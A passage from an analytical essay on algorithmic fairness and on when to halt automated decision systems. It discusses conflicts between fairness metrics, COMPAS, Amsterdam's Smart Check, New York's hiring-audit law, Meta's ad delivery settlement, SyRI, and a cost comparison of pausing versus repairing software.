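Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who are true cases. PPV is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and TPR is the share of true cases that the program flags. For group A, 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 gives 20%. For group B, 0.25 × 1/3 × 0.6 gives 5%.

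A predictive value of 75% means one wrong flag for every three correct ones. Group A has 300 correct flags and therefore 100 wrong ones, so 20% of its 500 reliable members are wrongly flagged. Group B has 120 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, so 5% of its 800 reliable members are wrongly flagged.

If a regulator ordered this program to have equal error rates, the easiest way to comply would be to flag another 120 reliable people in group B. That would raise the group's false positive rate to 20% and help nobody in group A. A flag would then be right 75% of the time in group A and 43% in group B. If the regulator instead required equal selection rates, and the program had to flag 280 people in each group, at least 80 of those flagged in group B would be reliable, even if the program's predictions were perfect, because the group has only 200 true cases.

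The conflict disappears if predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal, but Green considers both situations extremely rare. A more accurate program can still narrow the gaps. If the predictive value in the example rose to 90% in both groups and the program still found 60% of true cases, the false positive rates would fall to 6.7% and 1.7%. The gap between them would shrink from 15 points to 5 without making the other measures less equal.

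### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

In 2016, ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending, had exactly this argument. The journalists checked which defendants in Broward County, Florida, the police arrested again within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a flag, and their published counts give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
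|---|---|---|
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 63% | 59% |
| Share of true cases flagged | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and several academics agreed that this was the proper standard. Applying Chouldechova's formula to either column gives the false positive rate at the bottom, so both sides had their statistics right.

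The two standards address different people's concerns. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and would be misled if the same score meant different things for different races. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being jailed anyway. Northpointe's standard was also more convenient for vendors. Green notes that machine-learning models typically satisfy it by default, so a rule based on it would rarely force anyone to change a product.

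Neither standard can correct inaccurate data on reoffending. The base rates in Broward County are arrest rates. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the true rates of reoffending are closer together than 51% and 39%, and some of the flags counted as correct predicted only police attention.

### Amsterdam chooses a metric

Smart Check, Amsterdam's program for screening welfare applications, had unusually thorough safeguards. The city left out nationality and other sensitive traits, and used a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affected a score. It assessed the program's effect on human rights, and the Algorithm Register lists training and written instructions to stop employees from trusting the scores too much. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

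The city also had to choose a metric. It decided that the share of people wrongly flagged, out of everyone in a group, should be equal, because an investigation without good cause harms the person investigated. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who did worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
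| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

A city that cared only about the last measure would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people. The figures also imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others, but those rates depended on what staff considered worth investigating. If staff were prejudiced, their judgments distorted every measure except the first.

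Before using the model on anyone, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the bias against applicants with non-Western nationalities, the test showed that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The team corrected only the bias by nationality. Among past files that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. Among files that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western applicants and suspicious files in the data, and the gap in wrongful flags almost vanished. But the gap in the last measure grew substantially, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents. A more accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at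 once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically unavoidable. But reweighting old files adds no new information about the applicants.

In the live pilot, the bias reversed, and the program was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The journalists found no real improvement on the caseworkers. The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the program appeared to outperform the old method, that it produced fewer false positives, and that it may or may not have been discriminatory. The journalists used detailed figures that the city supplied, while the city's page gives none. Neither account is based on a direct comparison between the program and the caseworkers, because the program had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

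The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year to improve the program. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023 because the city could not be sure it did not discriminate, and the council later backed his decision. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center.

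The fairness norm prevented the city from adopting a program it could not vouch for, but it applied only to the software. Applicants went back to caseworkers who had their own biases, and the city repeatedly postponed a promised report on them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked the reporters why people hold AI to a higher standard than staff. One answer is that a program can repeat the same mistake across a whole city, but that does not justify ignoring the staff's mistakes.

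Hans de Zwart, the adviser who opposed the project, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Dividing the pilot's 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands would create 24 groups with an average of 67 people. At the caseworkers' flagging rate of 7%, each group would have about five flagged people, too few to tell bias from chance.

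### New York City requires an audit

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year for gaps in its results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no limit on the gaps, so an employer may report large gaps and keep using the software.

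Few employers have published audits or notices. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers as if they were looking for work and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use the same product, and only the one that admits to relying on it heavily needs an audit. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, considers itself exempt or uses no such software.

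Employers also have a reason not to disclose. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and applicants cannot sue under this law. But a published gap could help applicants win a discrimination case, which would cost the employer much more. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal rule protects employers from liability for what they disclose.

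*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete study of the audits. The team spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits from the law's first 16 months, which covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's. Wright's team had found that nearly all the ratios in a smaller sample were above that threshold. The results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio places the whole audit in the 53%. Both teams could study only results that somebody had chosen to publish.

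Missing data make even these results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and half of the white applicants, for a ratio of 0.8, and another 100 applicants did not give their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 20% and the ratio 0.4. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.4. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions, and 28% could have been if the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

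The law also lets auditors combine data from many employers, so an employer can publish results that include few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. For tools that give scores, auditors report how many people in each group scored above the median. That number is a poor guide to who gets an interview if a company interviews only the top 5%. The audits do not cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

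In December 2025 the state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, also criticized the city's enforcement, calling it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a copy of the comptroller's announcement on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

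The city has promised to improve enforcement, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, was a senior federal consumer protection official, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advises companies to reassess how they comply with the city's rules. Tougher enforcement may catch employers who ignore the law, but it will do less about those who can legally decide that the law does not apply to them. Reaching those employers would require changing the definition. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which could supply evidence for a stronger law.

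### Meta changes its housing advertisements

Enforcement had more effect on Meta, which owns Facebook. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Meta's software selects who in that audience sees the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that this selection could send housing ads to very different racial groups even when the advertiser chose the same audience for each ad.

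In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, and the two sides settled. Meta paid a fine of only $115,054, the legal maximum, but it also had to change its software under court supervision, with an outside reviewer checking the results. Meta's new Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the audience that was eligible to see it. If women make up half of the eligible audience but 65% of the views, the system adjusts the amount bid to show the advertisement to each person, so that more men see it. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference between the two audiences within 10% for sex in 91.7% of housing advertisements with enough views, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81%.

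Narayanan, who is sceptical of most fairness work, counts this among a small number of successes and says such changes would not have happened without public scrutiny and legal pressure. He also cites a later test, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), by Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and two co-authors, who placed real advertisements and confirmed that the system reduced the differences between groups. But the system also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

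The settlement's terms allowed this. They count views instead of people, so Meta can improve its figures by repeatedly showing an advertisement to the same few members of a group. They also do not stop Meta from narrowing a gap by showing housing offers to fewer people in the group that used to see more of them. Imana's team tested a simpler method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so fairer delivery did not require this loss. A rule that required Meta to reach more people in the disadvantaged group, as well as to reduce the gap, would have given it a reason to look for such a method.

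### What a good score leaves out

A coin toss does well on several fairness metrics. If the court in the first example flagged people at random with a probability of one half, it would flag about half of each group. Within each group, it would wrongly flag about half of the reliable people and miss about half of the unreliable ones. Selection rates and error rates would be equal across groups, but the flags would not help the court tell who is reliable. Only the predictive values would differ, because a random flag would be right 50% of the time in group A and 20% in group B.

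Narayanan thinks much hiring software has this problem. New York's auditors look for differences between groups, but the law does not require them to check whether a high score predicts good work. Narayanan calls this "a bandage for a bandage" because the software hides the fact that companies do not know how to choose among applicants, and the audit makes the software look respectable.

He also thinks useless software does harm even if it treats every group alike, since applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will score well. Employers mostly use video and game assessments for lower-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and seldom for the psychologists and engineers who build them. Low-income applicants therefore bear most of this burden. A fairness metric cannot detect that, because it compares only people assessed by the same tool.

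Metrics also do not measure whether people can challenge a decision. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal needed a way to make an official reconsider their case, and equal error rates would not have given them one. Narayanan has found that organisations fix a statistical gap more readily than they provide meaningful appeals. Appeals need staff, and saving on staff is a major reason organisations buy the software. Some vendors advertise full automation and then, when mistakes come to light, point to fine print requiring a person to make the final decision.

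Narayanan's last objection is political. In 2016, Amazon used data on costs and efficiency to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. An investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one of them. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but he does not think any formula can determine how much of the country's racial inequality Amazon has to correct, or at what cost. He wants that question settled in public debate, and he criticises researchers who hide it inside a technical definition. Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that people would resist many fairness measures once they recognised them as a form of affirmative action. In its 2026 opinion on Title VII, the Justice Department objected to adjusting hiring tools for racial balance, which suggests Barocas was right.

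Narayanan thinks organisations can still use bias metrics to look for problems in the whole process, but he opposes treating the metrics as targets. He would rather study the organisation together with its staff and the people it judges, and compare changes to the software with other ways of spending the money. For example, a welfare office with a fixed budget might do more good by helping more people than by predicting more precisely who needs help most.

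### Green's alternative

Green blames the conflict between metrics on formal fairness, his term for the narrow focus on single decisions that he criticises in college admissions. His alternative, substantive fairness, starts with the social hierarchy that produces differences between groups. He proposes reforms to reduce inequalities before the decision is made, and reforms to reduce the harm an unfavourable decision does to people.

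The court example shows how both could work. Suppose many members of group A miss court because they cannot get time off work or have no transport, and evening hearings and a new bus service cut the group's base rate of missed court dates from 50% to 30%. If the program's predictive value and the share of true cases it flags stayed the same, group A's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 8.6%. The gap with group B, whose rate is 5%, would shrink from 15 points to less than 4.

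The court could also change what happens to people who are flagged. If they are jailed, the 100 reliable people wrongly flagged in group A lose their freedom and perhaps their jobs. If they instead get a text message and a free ride to court, the false positive rates are just as unequal, but the people wrongly flagged lose almost nothing.

Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. It mainly avoids the choice between unfair options, and the mathematics still applies as long as base rates differ. Whether it works also depends on what the decision is for. A text reminder can replace jail for a defendant who might forget a court date, but an employer with one vacancy has to reject somebody, which harms that person. Reducing inequalities in schooling or health takes years, while judges have to decide about defendants now, so an official pursuing Green's reforms may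 still need a rule for the program already in use.

### Can stronger norms answer the critics?

Defenders of audits reply that people cannot contest a disparity they do not know about. Critics could argue about Smart Check in detail because Amsterdam had recorded the tool's errors by group. Flaws in New York's audits became known partly because the law made employers publish the audits. Even Narayanan mentions a British police force that changed a risk assessment tool after critics complained that it singled out people from poorer neighbourhoods.

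Many of Narayanan's complaints are about what current norms require, and a legislature can require more. It could make a vendor prove that its scores predict performance before an employer may use them, instead of waiting for an applicant to show a racial gap. It could also require anyone who uses the software to offer an appeal. Narayanan fears that enforcing a norm avoids politics, but it does not always do so. Elected legislators passed the Civil Rights Act and the Fair Housing Act after long public arguments. His objection is stronger when engineers choose a metric without telling anyone.

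Gerchick and colleagues recommend several inexpensive improvements to future audit laws. Employers should send every audit to a public archive and keep old versions available, because some employers in New York have overwritten last year's results with this year's. Audits should use a standard format, identify the software version and cover more groups. These changes would make it easier to see whether a product is improving.

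Disclosure still needs someone who can act on it. In Amsterdam, an alderman could stop the program when it failed its test. Meta had to meet numerical targets and answer to a court. A job applicant in New York who finds a bad audit can do little but apply elsewhere, perhaps to another employer that uses the same software. The city could enforce a rule that set a limit and made employers prove that their tools work, but some products could not meet it, and employers would have to stop using them.

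## When is halting deployment better than enforcing fairness norms?

Fairness norms and halting overlap, because a rule that some products cannot meet will take those products out of use. Under most norms, though, an organisation keeps using its system while it measures the harm and tries to reduce it. People who favour halting want the system switched off until the problem is solved, and some want it off for good.

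Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms. Their cases and others in Europe show that halting can take several forms, depending on who decides and how the system could return:

| Form | Who decides | How the system could return | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | A legislature or city council | The law changes. | San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city departments |
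| **Moratorium** | A legislature, regulator or company | The period ends, or somebody meets a condition. | A US regulator's five-year ban on facial recognition at Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain |
| **Court order** | A judge | The government changes the system or the law to satisfy the ruling. | The 2020 ruling against SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system |
| **Withdrawal** | The deployer or the vendor | The organisation changes its mind. | Amsterdam's decision to end Smart Check |

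The quickest way to halt deployment is often for the organisation to withdraw the system itself, but nobody outside can hold it to that decision. A ban is harder to reverse, but it can also block a later system that would have helped.

### SyRI, a system that outsiders could not check

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", was a Dutch system for identifying people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the immigration service could ask the minister of social affairs to combine their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, housing and property. The Hague District Court (2020) found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible".

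The software gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones. If a person's total passed a threshold, analysts reviewed the case and could issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

Civil rights groups sued the government in March 2018, and a trade union federation and the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty supported them. In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to a private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

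The court agreed with the government that fraud was costly enough to justify combining files, and that using risk profiles is not unlawful in itself. The claimants said that the SyRI projects had achieved little, but the court did not require proof in advance that the system worked.

The government lost because it would not reveal the risk model, even to the judges. It argued that people who knew the warning signs would change their behaviour to avoid detection. But it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the software would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. Without seeing the model, the court could not tell whether the safeguards against this were good enough. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it combined.

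So the court stopped SyRI without finding it inaccurate or biased. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents, but the judgment contains no such finding. The remedy was also narrow. The court declared that the rules on SyRI did not bind the claimants or the people they represented, but it left a broader data-sharing law in place and refused to order the government to disclose its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. The government could in principle have brought SyRI back under a law with more openness and independent checks.

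Philip Alston, the UN rapporteur, called the SyRI ruling one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a system, according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). The decision is important mainly because the court did not give the government the benefit of the doubt. SyRI may have treated everyone fairly, but the government had made this impossible to check.

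### How organisations come to abandon a system

SyRI's opponents needed a court ruling to stop it, but most of the organisations that abandoned a system in Johnson and colleagues' study did so by choice, usually after public criticism. Of the 40 campaigns studied, 24 ended with at least one organisation giving up the system. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so this is not a success rate for campaigns in general.

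A campaign against a system usually starts when people discover that it exists or does harm. They gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the organisation using the system. The organisation then decides what to do and, if it gives the system up, has to wind it down. Secrecy can delay the start of a campaign for a long time. Pittsburgh, for example, tried out predictive policing software for more than a year before the public learned about it from a report. Once a campaign is under way, publicity can speed it up. Oregon halted a four-year pilot of child protection software two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story about such tools.

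The criticism that worried Oregon was about racial bias in Allegheny County's similar tool. Later research suggests that the Allegheny tool, as staff used it, reduced racial gaps. Public pressure can therefore stop a system that might have helped, especially if nobody has compared it with the old process.

Going to court took much longer. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. In Arkansas, a similar algorithm stayed in use for about three years until a state court ruled against it. The state then paid $460,000 to three people. Hundreds of others with similar losses got nothing, and the organisation that developed the algorithm did not have to pay.

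Johnson and colleagues conclude that passing a new ban takes far less time than fighting a case under existing laws. Their comparison leaves out the time needed to win over legislators. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found that city bans on facial recognition and predictive policing followed years of campaigning.

Redden and colleagues searched for public systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found 61. Governments had already put 31 of these into use, while 9 ended after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that apparently came before any use, mostly on facial recognition. The researchers also counted the reasons, and many systems had more than one:

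| Reason for stopping | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| The government doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media coverage | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The government worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |

Doubts about whether a system worked were more than twice as common a reason for cancelling as governments' own worries about privacy, fairness and bias, so a fairness norm that only compares groups would miss the most common reason. But the researchers relied on experts, news stories and public documents, so they probably missed systems that officials dropped quietly, and the media's role may look larger than it was. They also did not know how many systems governments were still using, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 61 cases.

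The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate predictive policing software during a trial, and their findings helped persuade the state not to keep using it. By contrast, Michigan's unemployment agency used automated fraud detection from 2013 to 2015 and wrongly targeted thousands of people.

Switching a system off does little for the people it has already harmed. In most cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the organisation did not reconsider its past decisions. Employers, for example, did not review the applications their software had rejected. British exam boards were an exception, because after protests in 2020 they withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned to school leavers and used teachers' assessments instead. A court or legislature that halts a system could require such a review, but it would have to do so explicitly.

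### Systems that may be beyond repair

The simplest reason to halt a system is that it does not work. Hundreds of hospitals used a program sold by Epic, an American health technology company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares the company's figures with an independent test. Both measured how often the program gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, so guessing would achieve 50%. Epic claimed 76% to 83%, but the independent researchers found 63%.

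Epic stopped selling that version. According to Johnson and colleagues, the company then built a new one with different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A fault like this is a reason for a pause and perhaps a refund, but not for giving up on sepsis prediction.

Wang and colleagues argue that a class of systems they call predictive optimization has faults that no new version will remove. In these systems, machine learning predicts something about a person's future, and an organisation uses the prediction to decide how to treat that person. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool are examples, but PredPol is not, because it makes predictions about places. The researchers found 47 examples and chose eight with especially serious consequences. In each of the eight, they found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws they looked for.

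Two of the flaws are poor proxies, as in the hospital software that predicted spending, and unequal errors, as in COMPAS. The other five are:

- **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is moving to another city, extra tutoring will not keep her.
- **The tool may be used on different people from those it learned from.** A widely used bail tool learned from 1.5 million cases across the United States. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts there jail too many people.
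- **Lives are hard to predict.** A crime may be a spur-of-the-moment act that no earlier record could reveal.
- **Proper appeals are expensive.** They use up the savings that made the software attractive.
- **People adapt.** Some open credit cards they do not need because it raises their credit score, which tells a lender nothing new about whether they will repay.

Wang and colleagues want organisations to treat these systems as illegitimate by default and use only those they can justify beforehand. At present, critics usually have to prove harm after a system is running. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions to guide the justification. The standard would be higher when the decision is severe, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the system imposes a burden such as jail instead of offering an opportunity.

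That shift would have prevented many of the failures in this field, but a list of a system's flaws cannot show whether decisions are worse with it than without it. Judges and social workers also struggle to predict people's lives, and their decisions can be just as hard to appeal. The Allegheny tool is one of the eight examples, and a similar tool in Colorado reduced injuries to children in a randomised trial. Such a trial could meet Wang and colleagues' demand for evidence. But the county had to use the tool to run the trial, so a sensible presumption against such systems would need an exception for small, well-monitored trials.

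Fairness norms for individual systems can also miss harm that builds up across several systems. Redden and colleagues point out that some people deal with many automated systems while others deal with almost none. Suppose a poor family faces four systems, for benefits, housing, child protection and policing, and each wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. If the errors are independent, the family has about a 19% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. All four systems could pass the same audit. Stopping one or two might help the family more than making each slightly fairer.

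### When accuracy would not help

Some critics would object to a system even if it worked. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be using it to help decide whether to jail people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Some philosophers consider this unjust, however good the data, because it does not respect defendants as people who can choose to obey the law.

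Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, reach a similar conclusion without rejecting preventive detention in principle. American law allows it when the public's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. They take this to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it causes, and they used a survey to compare the two. The typical respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as being burgled, three days as bad as being robbed, and a month as bad as being seriously assaulted. Answers were similar across races, sexes and social classes, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

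In studies of COMPAS, even defendants in the highest risk group had only a 2.5% chance of being arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would therefore have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. The typical survey respondent considered a month in jail about as harmful as a serious assault, so if the offence was a serious assault, jailing all 40 would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

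Arrests understate crime because police do not catch everyone. But even if only one violent offence in ten led to an arrest, jailing four people for a month would prevent just one offence, and the harm would still be four times the benefit. The survey is limited because most respondents were imagining jail rather than remembering it, and the comparison leaves out harms to the wider community and people who might flee before trial. Still, the gap is so large that modest errors would not close it. To justify jailing the 40 people, one would have to care far less about their suffering than about a crime victim's. Stevenson and Mayson admit that many people feel this way about defendants, but think it conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

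Stevenson and Mayson's argument is a reason to stop most preventive detention, with or without a risk tool. A court that dropped its tool but let judges jail just as many people on instinct would leave the injustice in place and might make worse choices about whom to jail. In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm allowed New York to jail far fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Someone persuaded by Stevenson and Mayson could support the algorithm as a way to reduce detention, but oppose it if officials used it to justify the detentions that remained.

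Irreversible harm is another reason to halt a system before trying to fix it. An office can refund a false debt, but it cannot make up for a year in which a disabled person received too little care. Johnson and colleagues found a few organisations that paid people for financial losses, but none that made amends for psychological harm or damaged relationships. However, halting may also cause permanent harm, for example if child protection staff miss an abused child because they no longer see a score. Irreversibility therefore favours halting only if returning to the old process would cause less permanent harm than keeping the system.

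### McQuillan's case for refusal

Dan McQuillan, who teaches computing at Goldsmiths in London, wants governments to reject AI in public policy altogether. His *Public policymaking* argues that AI finds patterns in the world as it is without identifying what causes them, so when a government uses it on poverty or poor schooling, it ranks and excludes people instead of changing their circumstances. A family that software has labelled troubled may receive more visits from social services, and those visits may then seem to confirm the label.

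McQuillan also thinks AI makes officials less willing to listen. A model's score can seem more authoritative than what a claimant says. People know a great deal about their own lives, and he believes governments could have prevented both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal by listening to those affected. He worries that governments will even use chatbots to simulate public consultations.

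His last objection is that a government that relies on AI gives power to the few companies that can afford the largest data centres. He reports that applications for new housing in West London had to stop because data centres were using the available electricity. As an alternative, he proposes "decomputing": depending less on large-scale computing and giving more decisions to the people affected, for example through popular assemblies.

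McQuillan argues persuasively that AI cannot decide what a government owes its poorest citizens, but his claim that AI in policy will intensify injustice is too general for the evidence. Refusing AI would not have prevented Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic. The Colorado trial also found benefits for children. An assembly could decide how generous benefits should be, but somebody would still have to process thousands of claims, with or without software. The assembly could also decide whether to use software, which would give the people affected more say than Amsterdam's Participation Council had when it asked the city to stop Smart Check.

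### What halting costs

When an organisation stops using a system, something else has to take over. In Amsterdam, caseworkers with biases of their own did. In Arkansas, officials had to quickly create a new way of allocating home care after the court ruled against their algorithm. The more an organisation has built around a system, the harder it is to stop using it. An American charity for people with eating disorders dismissed its helpline staff shortly before users reported that its chatbot was giving dangerous advice. It withdrew the chatbot but could not simply go back to the helpline. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations plan and budget for a replacement before they need one.

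An organisation that stops using a predictive system can replace it with something other than the old process. For scarce opportunities such as college places or research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, in which the organisation sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among everyone who meets it. A lottery gives up some accuracy if the predictions are good, but very little if they are nearly worthless, and applicants do not have to guess how a program will score them. Lotteries would not suit bail, because two people in the same position should get the same decision. Published rules based on a few simple facts might be better for bail, because defendants could understand and dispute them.

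Halting a system also ends any good it was doing. A city that bans all risk scores in child protection because one was bad gives up the chance of results like Colorado's. The people who lose out may never know it, while people harmed by a system can sometimes identify it and complain.

Finally, a halted system may move somewhere less visible. Palo Alto stopped using PredPol, but public records later showed that the company had contracts with dozens of other American cities, many of which had not disclosed them. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of its technology in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software. Officers in some cities that banned facial recognition had neighbouring forces run searches for them.

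A law that names a practice is harder to evade than one that names a product. Making vendors pay part of the compensation would also help, since a vendor that loses one customer can otherwise sell the same product to the next. Redden and colleagues would require any agency that wants a new system to explain publicly how it has dealt with the failures of similar ones. An agency buying fraud detection software would have to discuss Michigan and Robodebt before it could start.

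### A comparison over three years

A simple example shows how the choice depends on the old process and the chance of a successful repair. Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly denies benefits to 3,000 people a year. The staff who made these decisions before wrongly denied 2,000. Engineers believe that a year of repair could cut the software's number to 1,000, and the probability that they succeed is p. The office plans for three years and considers three options:

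- **Halt permanently.** Staff make all the decisions and wrongly deny 2,000 people a year, or 6,000 in total.
- **Repair during use.** The software wrongly denies 3,000 people in the first year. If the repair succeeds, it wrongly denies 1,000 in each of the next two years, for a total of 5,000. If the repair fails and the office keeps the software anyway, the total is 9,000. On average this is 9,000 − 4,000p.
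- **Pause to repair.** Staff make the decisions in the first year and wrongly deny 2,000 people. The office restarts the software only if the repair succeeds, for a total of 4,000. Otherwise staff continue, and the total is 6,000. On average this is 6,000 − 2,000p.

| Expected wrongful denials | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt permanently** | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| **Repair during use** | 8,600 | 7,000 | 5,400 |
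| **Pause to repair** | 5,800 | 5,000 | 4,200 |

Pausing is the best option in every column. Even if the repair were certain to succeed, a pause would spare 1,000 people in the first year. Repairing the software during use is better than halting it permanently only if p is above 0.75. The threshold is that high partly because the office keeps the software after a failed repair. If the office committed to switching it off instead, the average for repair during use would fall to 7,000 − 2,000p, and the threshold would drop to 0.5.

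These results change if engineers need live use to find the faults, which can happen, since Smart Check's bias reversed only in its live pilot. If no repair is possible while the software is off, a pause achieves no more than permanent halting, and the office has to decide whether p is high enough to justify keeping the software running. Alternatively, the office could let the software handle a tenth of applications during the year of repair, while staff handle the rest. That would cause only 100 more wrongful denials than a full pause. If this small trial was enough to find the faults, the expected total at p = 0.5 would be 5,100. The engineers could also have the software score every application but keep the scores hidden, which would harm no applicants but would not show how staff respond to the scores.

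The ranking of the options also changes if the old process was worse. Suppose staff used to wrongly deny 4,000 people a year, so the software is an improvement even before it is repaired. At p = 0.5, a permanent halt would then lead to 12,000 wrongful denials, a pause to 9,000, and repair during use to 7,000. An office that never measured its staff's mistakes cannot tell whether a pause would protect people or harm them.

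A deployer may also profit from the harm, because it saves money on every claim it refuses. It then has little reason to work hard on a repair, and p may be close to 0.1. Repair during use would then lead to 8,600 wrongful denials, far more than either kind of halting. A pause can raise p, because the deployer loses the software's savings until the repair succeeds. If p rose to 0.5, the expected total under a pause would be 5,000. But the deployer would also be tempted to claim a success it had not achieved. If it restarted the unrepaired software after a year, the total would be 8,000, so someone independent has to judge whether the repair worked.

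The example includes only wrongful denials and weights them equally. Suppose the staff's 2,000 mistakes fell equally on two groups, but all of the repaired software's 1,000 mistakes fell on one of them. That group would gain nothing from the repair, even though the total had halved. The office would still need a fairness norm to decide whether the software was ready to restart. The value of p would not matter to someone who thinks the office should not do this kind of screening at all.

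### Bans and duties in the EU's AI Act

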